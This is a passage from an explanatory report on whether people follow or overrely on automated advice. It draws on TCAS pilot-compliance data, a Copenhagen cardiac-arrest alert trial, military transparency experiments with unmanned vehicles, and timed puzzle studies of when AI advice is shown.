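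The rule has exceptions for cases where the pilot has information the system lacks. American crews may decline a command if they believe following it would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. Under FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". Surgeons, by contrast, may have to answer for following advice.

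### How often pilots comply

Pilots do not reliably follow TCAS commands, even though they are trained and required to. In twelve months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours, Michalski and Drozdowski found 1,176 first commands that lasted at least eight seconds. They judged compliance with most of these in two ways. The strict method compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed TCAS required. The lenient method allowed the pilot five seconds to react and gave credit for progress after that.

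| Response after eight seconds | Strict method (1,032 commands) | Lenient method (894 commands) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The drop from 34% to 1% comes mostly from a change in what counts as going the wrong way. About two-thirds of the commands were to level off, typically when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude. Under the strict method, an aircraft that is still climbing eight seconds later counts as going the wrong way, even if the pilot has begun to level off. Under the lenient method, it counts only if the pilot has made matters worse. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends the lenient method, which is fairer because even a textbook response to a command to descend from level flight takes slightly more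 than eight seconds.

But even by the lenient method, pilots fully followed only 31% of commands to climb or descend, the ones that matter most. In the closest encounters in which TCAS commanded a descent, aircraft that complied by the strict standard passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 60 feet for those that went the wrong way. Those averages come from just four and two encounters, respectively, so they only illustrate the danger. The recordings date from before October 2020, and pilots may have improved since.

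Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots failed to comply. One likely reason pilots ignore commands to level off is that they already plan to do so. A pilot knows that the controller has assigned her an altitude 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, but TCAS reacts to how fast the two are converging. The command therefore looks like a false alarm to her, and *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* names frequent false alarms as a cause of poor compliance. However, she does not know whether the other crew will stop at its own assigned altitude.

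By the strict standard, pilots above 29,000 feet followed only 4 of 28 commands to climb. This is hard to explain by another common belief, that pilots ignore commands because they can see the other aircraft. That should happen mostly at low altitude, where aircraft fly more slowly and closer together. Whatever the reasons, many of these responses look like underreliance.

### Clearer commands and better training

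In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) came closest to testing whether pilots would comply more often if they saw more of the reasons for a command. Changing the display of surrounding traffic had no significant effect on compliance, but a training programme improved it. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of the time a command lasted, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. The experiment suggests that showing pilots more information is not enough to improve compliance. It does not rule out that a well-chosen reason would help, because a traffic display shows evidence rather than reasons.

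The wording of the command has mattered more. An earlier version of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. *TCAS II version 7.1* reports that EUROCONTROL found many cases in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level-off, level-off", which an FAA booklet says makes it clearer that the pilot must reduce the vertical rate. Adding a good reason to the old phrase would still have left pilots to work out which way to adjust.

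Training also covers the known limits of TCAS. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots typically learn that it withholds some commands at certain altitudes, that an aircraft may be unable to follow a command after an engine failure, and that TCAS can fail when it loses data from other instruments. These limits can change. After a mid-air collision near Washington in January 2025, NASA's *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* asked pilots about changing the alerts ACAS X gives at low altitude.

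Airlines could train pilots more thoroughly. In *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots reported practising rarer commands, such as those that send the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude, only around 30% of the time. But among pilots involved in cases where a crew did not follow a command, only about 5% reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. A complete lack of recent training therefore explains few of these cases.

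A manufacturer can also change what the pilot has to do. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of commands in congested airspace and another that helps crews follow them using the autopilot. But in Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, an automatic response increased full compliance overall while greatly reducing it when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

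### An alert for cardiac arrest

When somebody's heart stops, a bystander needs to start chest compressions at once. The dispatcher who answers the emergency call must recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's description and then give instructions. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without compressions. In Copenhagen, where the dispatchers are nurses and paramedics, they recognise about three-quarters of cardiac arrests.

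In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether a machine-learning model could raise that share. The model analysed calls and calculated every second how likely it was that the patient was in cardiac arrest. Once the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. The alert didn't show which words had triggered it or how confident the model was. Dispatchers could ignore it, but if they heeded it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

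Between September 2018 and December 2019, the model raised an alert in 5,847 calls. The researchers randomised 5,242 of these, showing the alert in about half and suppressing it in the rest. They then excluded false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already started compressions. That left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
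|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. For recognition, the counts give a 95% confidence interval from about 2 percentage points worse with the alert to 7 points better, which does not rule out a useful benefit. The possible improvement was also limited, because the comparison included only calls the model had flagged, and dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of those arrests. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points, less than the 10-point difference the researchers had planned the trial around.

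The times are better evidence of the alert's effect, because there was room to improve them, and they barely differed. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those who did not see it.

The model detected 85.0% of the 1,110 cardiac arrests among all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But it also raised many more false alarms, and most of its alerts were wrong because cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls. Among 10,000 calls, about 66 would be arrests, and the model would detect 56 of them. It would also flag 2.6% of the other 9,934 calls, or 258. Only 56 of its 314 alerts, or about 18%, would be right, so a dispatcher who doubted an alert was usually correct.

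### Were missing explanations to blame?

Amann and colleagues suggest that dispatchers made little use of the alert because they did not trust it, possibly due to the false alarms and the lack of any explanation. They imagine a version that highlights the words that most influenced the model. Suppose a caller says early on that her husband is snoring, and the dispatcher takes this to mean that he is breathing. Noisy gasps can be a sign of cardiac arrest, so highlighting "snoring" could make the dispatcher reconsider.

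They also argue that an alert without an explanation drives a dispatcher's decision instead of supporting it, because if she disagrees, she can only choose whether to follow it. They think there would be no valid argument against including explanations if well-validated ones that users could easily understand were available.

The interruption argument is one of these, since the dispatcher would be reading while she listens and talks to a frightened caller. Amann and colleagues themselves cite research in which a transparent model made people less likely to notice its errors, possibly because they had too much information to process. The version with explanations that they describe is also hypothetical. Two of the researchers had initiated the technology and worked on the trial, so they know it well but also have a stake in its success.

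A dispatcher can also do more than follow or dismiss the alert. According to Amann and colleagues, the protocol required her to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Asking takes a few seconds and produces new evidence about the patient, whereas highlighted words only show what the caller has already said. The highlight on "snoring" would be useful mainly for showing her what to ask about.

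Blomberg and colleagues put more weight on other remedies. They regret not having educated the dispatchers more about the system, and they recommend reducing its false alarms. The trial can't show which remedy would work, because no group received explanations or extra training. A later trial could compare dispatchers who get the alert alone, with highlighted words, or after thorough training.

There is little evidence from elsewhere. *Detecting out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using artificial intelligence*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), describes a pilot of a similar system from the company Corti, which began in France and Italy in 2018. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2026), a systematic review, included only three studies on recognising cardiac arrest and activating the emergency response. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical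 Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses the Copenhagen system as its example of a lack of explanations. The alert did lack explanations, but this doesn't show that providing them would have changed the result.

### When a procedure can replace an explanation

| | TCAS | Copenhagen alert |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Pilots must comply, with narrow exceptions | Dispatchers could ignore it |
| Training | Covers both the manoeuvres and the system's limits | Too little, in the researchers' own view |
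| Action | One vertical manoeuvre | Question the caller, send help and give instructions |
| A check the person can make in time | Looking for the other aircraft, which may be out of sight | Asking whether the patient is conscious and breathing |
| Price of obeying a false alarm | Usually a small change of altitude | An ambulance and a doctor sent urgently to the wrong case |

A duty to comply with an alert makes sense if complying does more good than harm overall, even if most alerts are wrong. If dispatchers had treated every alert in the trial as a cardiac arrest, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 more ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances the city has and how many of those 54 people would have lived. Managers can decide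 that in advance, as a hospital can for its surgeons.

The case for strict compliance is stronger in the air because a pilot can seldom improve on the command in the time she has. She may know her assigned altitude, but TCAS has better information about how fast the gap is closing, and the Tupolev collided because its crew followed the controller instead. A dispatcher hears the same call as the model and can get information the model lacks by asking the caller, so a duty to check would suit her better than a duty to comply. She could ask about breathing at every alert and start instructions for compressions unless the answer was clearly reassuring. This would avoid many of the unnecessary ambulances, and she would not need to know why the model had raised the alert.

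The pilots' record shows that writing such a duty into a protocol would not be enough. Under the Copenhagen protocol, dispatchers were already supposed to follow up on alerts, but Amann and colleagues report that they rarely did so adequately. IATA wants airlines to use recorded flight data to find poor responses to TCAS and correct them in training. Emergency services could do the same with their recorded calls. In Copenhagen, they could start with the 22 cardiac arrests that dispatchers failed to recognise while a correct alert was on the screen.

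## Operators of unmanned vehicles who see more or less of the system's reasoning

The Copenhagen trial could not show whether reasons would have helped the dispatchers, because none of them saw any. Military researchers have tested this more directly in simulations of unmanned vehicles, where they give everyone equally reliable recommendations and vary how much of the reasoning appears on the screen. Showing more of the reasoning often made people more accurate, but in most of these experiments it did so by helping them accept correct advice, and it had little effect on how many of the system's mistakes they caught. One experiment also shortened the deadline, and showing more of the reasoning did not make up for the lost time.

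### Three levels of transparency

Much of this research uses a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It builds on Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: noticing what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Chen and colleagues sorted the information a system can show by which of these levels it should support.

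| Level | What the screen shows | Example for a military convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The proposal and its goal | Leave the planned road and take the detour |
| 2 | The reasons for it | There may be a bomb on the planned road |
| 3 | The expected outcome and how certain it is | The detour will add ten minutes and is probably safe |

The model groups facts about the case with facts about the program's internal workings. "There may be a bomb on the road" and "the program gives bombs a high weight" both belong to Level 2, although a convoy leader can ask her commander about the bomb but has no one to ask about the weight. The model also leaves out how long each item takes to read.

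### A convoy with a route adviser

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested Level 2 information on 60 people recruited through a university in Florida, with an average age of 21. Each supervised a convoy of three vehicles, two of them unmanned, on a planned route through a simulated city. When an icon on the map marked a possible danger ahead, a program called RoboLeader recommended a detour. A commander sent messages saying whether the danger was real or had passed. If it had passed, the right decision was to reject the detour.

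RoboLeader made 18 recommendations over three half-hour missions, 12 of them right and 6 wrong. The participants also watched camera images for hostile people and answered the commander's questions, with a new message arriving about every 30 seconds.

Wright and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 20. The first group saw only the recommendation. The second also saw a reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw both of these and how many hours ago the danger had been reported. Wright and colleagues expected the second group to do best, because they thought the third would be overloaded with information.

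| Experiment 1 | No reason | Reason | Reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Average decision time, in seconds | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

People accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations that came without a reason, but fewer than a fifth of those that came with one. They rejected about as many right recommendations in both cases, so the reasons helped them tell right advice from wrong. Giving a reason did not reliably change how long they took to decide.

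The overall score rose from 14.1 to 15.7 out of 18, which just missed statistical significance, while wrong acceptances clearly fell. The gain in score looks smaller because someone who accepted every recommendation would already score 12.

All participants could already see the danger on the map and read the commander's messages, so in principle none of them needed RoboLeader's reason. The reason may still have helped by making the recommendation easier to check. A participant who read "possible roadside bomb" knew which of the commander's messages to recall, and could reject the detour at once if the commander had just reported that there was no bomb. Participants who saw only "take the detour" first had to work out which danger had prompted it.

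Adding the age of the report undid most of the benefit, which is surprising because an old report is more likely to be out of date. Nobody had told the participants how to use the age, and Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity led them to defer to the program. A fresh report could also have made the danger seem real even when the commander had just said it had passed.

Another possibility, which Wright and colleagues suspect, is that these participants checked the recommendations less carefully because they were paying more attention to the convoy's surroundings. They scored higher on questions about those surroundings than participants who saw only the reason, and they felt less hurried. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but participants who saw one extra number in a short message accepted more than twice as many errors.

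The group that performed best trusted the system least and rated it less usable than the other two groups did. These participants had the most practice at finding fault with the system, and some distrust was warranted because it was wrong one time in three. If the army had chosen the display that participants trusted most, it would have chosen one whose users let through an average of 2.65 out of 6 errors over one whose users let through 1.14.

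The participants were busy, but they did not have to decide by a deadline. They had 15 seconds to click a button acknowledging each recommendation, which all of them managed. The simulation then paused until they accepted or rejected it, so no bomb came closer and no hostile person walked past the camera while they thought about the reason. The pause removed the danger described in the interruption argument, where a surgeon's patient keeps bleeding while she reads. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short reason can reduce overreliance among people with several tasks, but weak evidence about its effect when time is running out.

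The results also raise a doubt about the three-level model, which holds that reasons improve decisions by helping people understand the situation. The group given reasons caught far more errors but did not score significantly higher on questions that tested understanding. The questions may have been too coarse to detect a difference, or the reasons may have helped people check the recommendation without teaching them more about the road.

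### When the map already shows both roads

In Experiment 1, the map showed dangers on the planned road but nothing about the detour. Wright and colleagues ran Experiment 2 with another 60 people and a map that showed possible dangers on both. RoboLeader's explanations were also more detailed, listing each danger with a high, medium or low weight, such as a possible bomb (high), a possible sniper (medium) and dense fog (low). The last group again saw how old each report was.

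| Experiment 2 | No reasons | Weighted reasons | Weighted reasons and their ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Average decision time, in seconds | 10.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people accepted wrong recommendations, to their scores or to their trust. One reason is that there was little overreliance to reduce, since people accepted only one in six wrong recommendations even without an explanation. Another is that most of the explanation repeated what they could see on the map, apart from the weights, which they had no way to check.

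The fuller map also made people reject far more correct advice, so evidence about the case was not clearly a better substitute for an explanation. In Experiment 2, participants without reasons were more suspicious of RoboLeader but no better at judging it. They accepted about 9 of the 18 recommendations, compared with about 14 for participants without reasons in Experiment 1, and made slightly fewer correct decisions.

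Wright and colleagues suggest this happened because the fuller map showed one item about the planned road and two about the detour, which gave people more reasons to reject the detour than to accept it. They warn that this makes the two experiments hard to compare. The weights in the explanations are another difference between the experiments, so the effect of the map alone is unknown.

Experiment 2 suggests that long explanations may draw attention away from other tasks. Participants whose messages included the ages spotted an average of 40 hostile people on the cameras, compared with 45 for those given no reasons and 48 for those given reasons alone. Experiment 1, which used shorter messages, showed no such drop. Measuring only the quality of the route decisions would not reveal this effect.

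### Twenty-five seconds or twelve

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested the effect of a deadline directly. They work at the University of Western Australia, where a laboratory has run a series of experiments on the same kind of task. A participant chooses which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission. The better choice depends on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. The importance of each factor varies by mission, and conditions such as rain or traffic can change these factors. A program called the Recommender suggests a vehicle, and the participant accepts the suggestion or chooses the other.

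A hypothetical mission shows what greater transparency adds. Arrival time counts for 80%, and the vehicles are equal in everything else. Vehicle 1 has a time score of 30 and vehicle 2 has 38, where lower is better. Rain on vehicle 1's path raises its score by 12 to 42, so vehicle 2 is the right choice. The Recommender does not account for the rain and advises vehicle 1.

With low transparency, the participant sees how heavily the Recommender weights each factor. To catch the error, she has to find the rain on the map, add 12 to 30 and compare the result with 38. With high transparency, she also sees a bar chart of the Recommender's scores. Vehicle 1's bar shows 30 and has no rain symbol above it, so she can catch the error by noticing that the rain symbol on the map is missing from the chart.

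The chart shows the numbers that the Recommender used, so unlike the surgeon's heat map, it can't misrepresent what the system did. A missing rain symbol always means that the Recommender ignored the rain.

Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. The shorter deadline made them less accurate in accepting and rejecting advice and increased their workload. High transparency made them more accurate, and they trusted the system more and found it more usable. But transparency did not reduce the harm done by the shorter deadline.

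Those last two findings are easy to confuse. These invented percentages of correct decisions show how they differ:

| Possible result | Low transparency, 25 s | High transparency, 25 s | Low transparency, 12 s | High transparency, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps equally at both speeds | 80 | 86 | 70 | 76 |
| Offsets the time pressure | 80 | 86 | 70 | 84 |
| Helps only when there is time | 80 | 86 | 70 | 70 |

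Whether transparency offsets the pressure depends on how its benefit changes with the deadline:

offset = (high − low at 12 s) − (high − low at 25 s)

If transparency improves performance by six points at both speeds, the offset is 6 − 6 = 0. People in a hurry do better with the fuller display than without it, but hurrying still lowers their performance by ten points. If transparency adds 14 points under time pressure and six when there is more time, the offset is 14 − 6 = 8, and hurrying lowers performance with the fuller display by only two points. If it adds six points only when there is time, the offset is 0 − 6 = −6. Tatasciore and Loft's results look most like equal help at both speeds, although a benefit averaged over two deadlines could be somewhat smaller at the shorter one.

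On this evidence, a designer working with a 12-second deadline should still prefer the fuller display, but a clearer display is not a reason for a commander to shorten the deadline. In the example, a hurried person with high transparency scores 76, below the 80 scored by an unhurried person with low transparency.

The result counts against a strong form of the interruption argument, in which a fuller explanation does harm when time is short. Twelve seconds was short for this task. In a similar experiment from the laboratory that allowed up to a minute, correct decisions took 14 seconds on average even when people saw no extra information. The chart may have worked despite the deadline because participants could read the total from a bar instead of adding up the numbers themselves. An explanation that only gave them more to read might have worked less well.

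### More right advice accepted, but few more errors caught

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports another experiment with the Recommender. According to that paper, the accuracy gain in Tatasciore and Loft's study came more from people accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. High transparency also made people more inclined to agree with the system.

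In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six of the laboratory's experiments, two of them new, and found the same pattern. With high transparency, people accepted more correct advice, decided faster, felt less workload and trusted the system more. They did not reject significantly more incorrect advice, and they agreed with the Recommender more readily.

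The laboratory measures accuracy with two quantities from signal detection theory, a method for separating the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of right recommendations a person accepts, F is the share of wrong ones she accepts, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Higher sensitivity means she is better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative bias means she leans towards agreeing.

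Sensitivity can rise even when people reject no more wrong recommendations. Suppose people accept 30% of wrong recommendations with either display, but high transparency raises their acceptance of right ones from 88% to 92%. Sensitivity rises from 1.70 to 1.93, and bias moves from −0.33 to −0.44. If the system is right in 80 of 100 missions, people accept about three more right recommendations with high transparency, but they still accept six of the 20 wrong ones.

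Those three decisions are a real gain, since underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance. But people who call for explanations usually want them to help users catch a system's mistakes. Judging by the pooled evidence, the Recommender's chart mainly reassures people when the Recommender is right. That benefit would matter little if a wrong recommendation could kill someone and rejecting a right one would only waste fuel.

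Three differences from the Recommender experiments may explain why reasons prevented so many wrong acceptances in the first convoy experiment. People without a reason accepted over half of the wrong advice, which left more room for improvement. The experiment also compared a reason with none, whereas the Recommender experiments usually compared a fuller explanation with a sparser one. Finally, people who often meet errors have more cause to look for them, and RoboLeader was wrong one time in three, while the Recommender was typically wrong only one time in four or five.

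*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* supports the last of these explanations. Its participants learned before each set of missions how reliable the advice would be. According to the summary of the results in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, high transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the system was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable, possibly because they no longer examined the explanation closely enough. Explanations may therefore become less useful for catching a recommender's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer.

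An explanation can lead operators to check advice less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify advice about unmanned vehicles with a calculator, but doing so cost them money. When a decision carried a higher financial risk, they used the calculator more and rejected more wrong advice. Greater transparency made them verify the advice less, seemingly because they treated the explanation as a check in itself, and their decisions were no more accurate. In another experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), transparency made people reject less of the wrong advice and made them worse overall at telling right advice from wrong.

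### Choosing, warning and leaving out the recommendation

If people don't examine a full explanation, one remedy might be to show it only when they ask for it. Tatasciore and colleagues expected people to read the extra information more carefully if they had chosen to see it. In two experiments, students could choose low or high transparency for each mission. They chose high transparency for only 39% and 43% of missions, although it carried no penalty and appeared immediately. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it.

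The first group sensibly asked for the fuller display more often on missions they had rated as difficult, but a larger penalty for a wrong decision made no significant difference to how often participants asked. Having the choice did not make participants more accurate than a fixed display did. Those in the first experiment also reported a higher workload when they could choose, perhaps because deciding whether to read an explanation takes effort. Someone with 12 seconds would also lose some of that time to the decision.

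A system could instead state how confident it is. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students had up to 25 seconds to judge advice that was right three times in four. For about half of them, the system also showed whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident each time. When it was only somewhat confident, people rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and they decided more slowly and felt a higher workload. The gains and losses cancelled out, so the group with confidence information was no more accurate than the group without it.

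The students treated the confidence information as a general signal to be suspicious. This would have helped if low confidence had also led them to find the actual error, which the high-transparency chart gave them the means to do. But the confidence information was no more useful with that chart than with the sparser one, so it apparently did not help them see what was wrong.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a warning that appeared when a participant's trust was inappropriate and told them to take their time and check the display carefully. Transparency again improved accuracy and speed, but the warning had no benefit, with or without transparency. Such a warning would be even less useful under a short deadline, when people don't have time to slow down.

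A more radical idea is to leave out the recommendation, which is close to Miller's proposal to give people evidence and let them decide. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. They assigned each of 142 students to one of three displays. One gave no extra information, a medium display showed the system's final score for each vehicle on each factor, and a full display also showed how the system had arrived at those scores. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without, and had up to a minute for each mission.

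Recommendations raised the share of correct decisions from 85% to 89% and made them about a second faster. When students saw recommendations, those with extra information were significantly more accurate than those without it. Without recommendations, the extra information made no significant difference. However, the difference between these two effects was not itself significant, so it is not clear that information helps only when it accompanies advice. It is safer to conclude that leaving out the recommendation did not improve decisions.

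The students examined the information slightly better without a recommendation, correctly judging whether it was accurate 94% of the time, compared with 93% when they also saw advice. This gives some support to Miller's concern that advice discourages people from thinking, but the effect is tiny and did not lead to better choices. The result also fits the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, where showing evidence alone looked better partly because the system was wrong half the time.

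Gegoff and colleagues' findings about speed may be the most useful ones for somebody designing an explanation:

| Display | Average time for a correct decision |
|---|---|
| No extra information | 14.2 seconds |
| Final scores only | 19.9 seconds |
| Final scores and how the system calculated them | 15.7 seconds |

The full display showed more information than the medium one, but people using it decided four seconds faster and reported a lower workload. A student who sees only a final score of 42 has to redo the sum to find out whether it is right. If she sees "30 + 12" and a rain symbol above the bar, she can compare each part with the map. The extra detail made checking easier, and an explanation is worth consulting only if the mistakes it prevents matter more than the effort of checking it. Limiting an explanation to a certain number of words or symbols could therefore make it slower to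 use.

### From students to licensed professionals

Nearly all of these results come from students and other novices. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* covers a wider range of work. It reports several studies in which transparency improved decisions about proposals, and others in which it sped up responses. In one of the latter, people evaluated plans for a joint mission of a helicopter and unmanned aircraft faster. In another, people responded faster to a system malfunction when they used displays designed for transparency.

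*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) examined transparency with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Transparency meant that crews could directly observe the automation's responsibilities, actions and effects. This is broader than explaining a recommendation. An operator who sees that a pump has started automatically may respond faster without having any advice to accept or reject. Research with professional crews in a realistic control room is valuable, but this study addresses a different question from the Recommender experiments.

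*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a closer comparison, an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) in which pilots received advice about ice forming on their aircraft. Some saw the system's confidence in each case, while others learned only how reliable it was overall. The pilots who saw its confidence in each case were less likely to follow wrong advice, but they commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. The students with the Recommender also became more suspicious when confidence was low, so professional experience does not seem to remove that tendency.

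Practice might make explanations more useful. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the high-transparency display brought no benefit in the first set of 50 missions. In the third and last set, people who used it were faster and better at telling right advice from wrong than people with the sparser display. Professionals who used the same display every day could learn where to look for errors, and a single session of two and a half hours would underestimate how much it helps them. But the comparison included fewer than 60 people in each set, and it can't show whether the benefit would keep growing over months of use.

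Professionals also have knowledge that the students lacked. An experienced operator might recognise a flawed recommendation without the chart, but she might also hold beliefs that conflict with the explanation, as the employment counsellors did in the study by Wan and colleagues. Such a conflict could hardly arise among the students, who had no firm beliefs about how much rain delays an imaginary vehicle.

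The task was also unusually well suited to explanation. Each mission had a correct answer that followed from numbers on the screen, and the map showed all the information the Recommender needed, so a participant with enough time could verify an explanation completely. Someone flying a drone over a real city may have to decide whether a report is true, whether the camera has missed someone and whether the weather will change. In that setting, a chart could show the system's calculations accurately and still leave out the fact that makes its advice wrong.

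The stakes were also low, with a bonus of at most 30 Australian dollars for good performance. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that the task has less complex information and fewer competing demands than the real job, and they call for studies of experts in more realistic simulations. They also cite earlier research in which a second task made people less accurate and transparency did not make up for the loss. The most informative new experiment would repeat the comparison of 25 and 12 seconds with trained operators who have other work to do at the same time.

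## Timed puzzles: whether advice comes before or after the person's own answer

The operators in the military simulations saw each recommendation before forming their own view. A designer could instead hold the advice back until the person has answered, so that it can't replace her own thinking. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured how this order affects accuracy and response time when people are in a hurry.

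### Treating aliens against the clock

Participants, recruited and paid online, played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own treatment plan, a set of rules leading from symptoms to medicines. One alien was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, with a migraine and brain fog. Under its plan, brain fog led to low blood pressure. When low blood pressure occurred together with migraine, thirst and bloating, the treatment was tranquilizers. Tranquilizers accounted for four of the symptoms, so they were the best medicine and earned a full point. Vitamins also fitted the rules but accounted for only three symptoms, so they earned half a point. Anything else earned nothing.

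A red box showed the AI's recommended medicine and a one-line explanation. The explanation always named one of the alien's intermediate symptoms, such as low blood pressure, which participants could check against the rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so a person who always accepted its advice would score 70%.

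Some participants got no advice, some saw it at once, and some saw it after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a random mixture of these. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Half saw a clock counting down a suggested 60 seconds for each alien, plus 20 seconds to reconsider if the advice came after their first answer. When the time ran out, the clock turned red and counted into negative numbers, but nothing else happened.

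| | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds per alien, no clock | Seconds per alien, clock | Overreliance, no clock | Overreliance, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice at once | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Overreliance here includes accepting a second-best medicine as well as a wrong one. Without time pressure, the three groups with advice did not differ significantly in score, speed or overreliance. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice immediately were 14 seconds faster than those who gave their own answer before seeing it. They also overrelied more, but their scores were not significantly lower.

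Early advice probably saved time by offering a shortcut. A person who sees "tranquilizers" at once can check that one medicine and stop, while a person who has to answer first must search the whole plan without help. People who weren't under time pressure seem to have made little use of the shortcut, since early advice saved them only three seconds. Stopping after a quick check also explains some of the overreliance, because a second-best medicine passes the check.

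Overreliance could be 15 percentage points higher without a clear loss in score because the AI's advice fell short of the best answer in only 40 out of 100 puzzles. The increase therefore means that people accepted the weaker advice in six more puzzles. In some of those they still earned half a point, and in others they might have gone wrong without the advice.

Which order is better depends on whether the time saved can be spent on other cases. At these average speeds, a person with early advice would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, compared with about 22 aliens and 17 points for a person who answered first. Early advice would suit a clinician with a queue of patients, provided that a wrong treatment does no more harm than a missed one. With a single patient and a minute to decide, finishing in 41 seconds is no better than finishing in 55, so the lower overreliance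 that comes with answering first is worth having.

In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. Early advice was again faster under the clock, at 39 seconds against 56, but the clock did not significantly increase overreliance on it. One reason is that people who had worked against the clock kept hurrying in blocks without it, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave each person only one kind of block in the larger experiment.

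Neither experiment separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the recommendation, because everyone who saw one saw the other. The line about low blood pressure may have helped people check the advice, or it may have made bad advice more convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* provides some evidence for the second possibility, since written explanations in that study increased reliance largely when the prediction was wrong. But those explanations were harder to check than a rule on the screen, and the participants had no deadline.

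### People who habitually accept bad advice

Swaroop and colleagues also split participants in half by how often they overrelied on the AI. The half that overrelied more answered faster. Under time pressure, they scored higher than people without advice but no higher than the AI alone, while the other half outscored both.

This is partly true by definition, since accepting bad advice lowers a person's score. The researchers therefore sorted people by their behaviour in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten. The same pattern appeared, so overreliance was at least a stable habit within one session.

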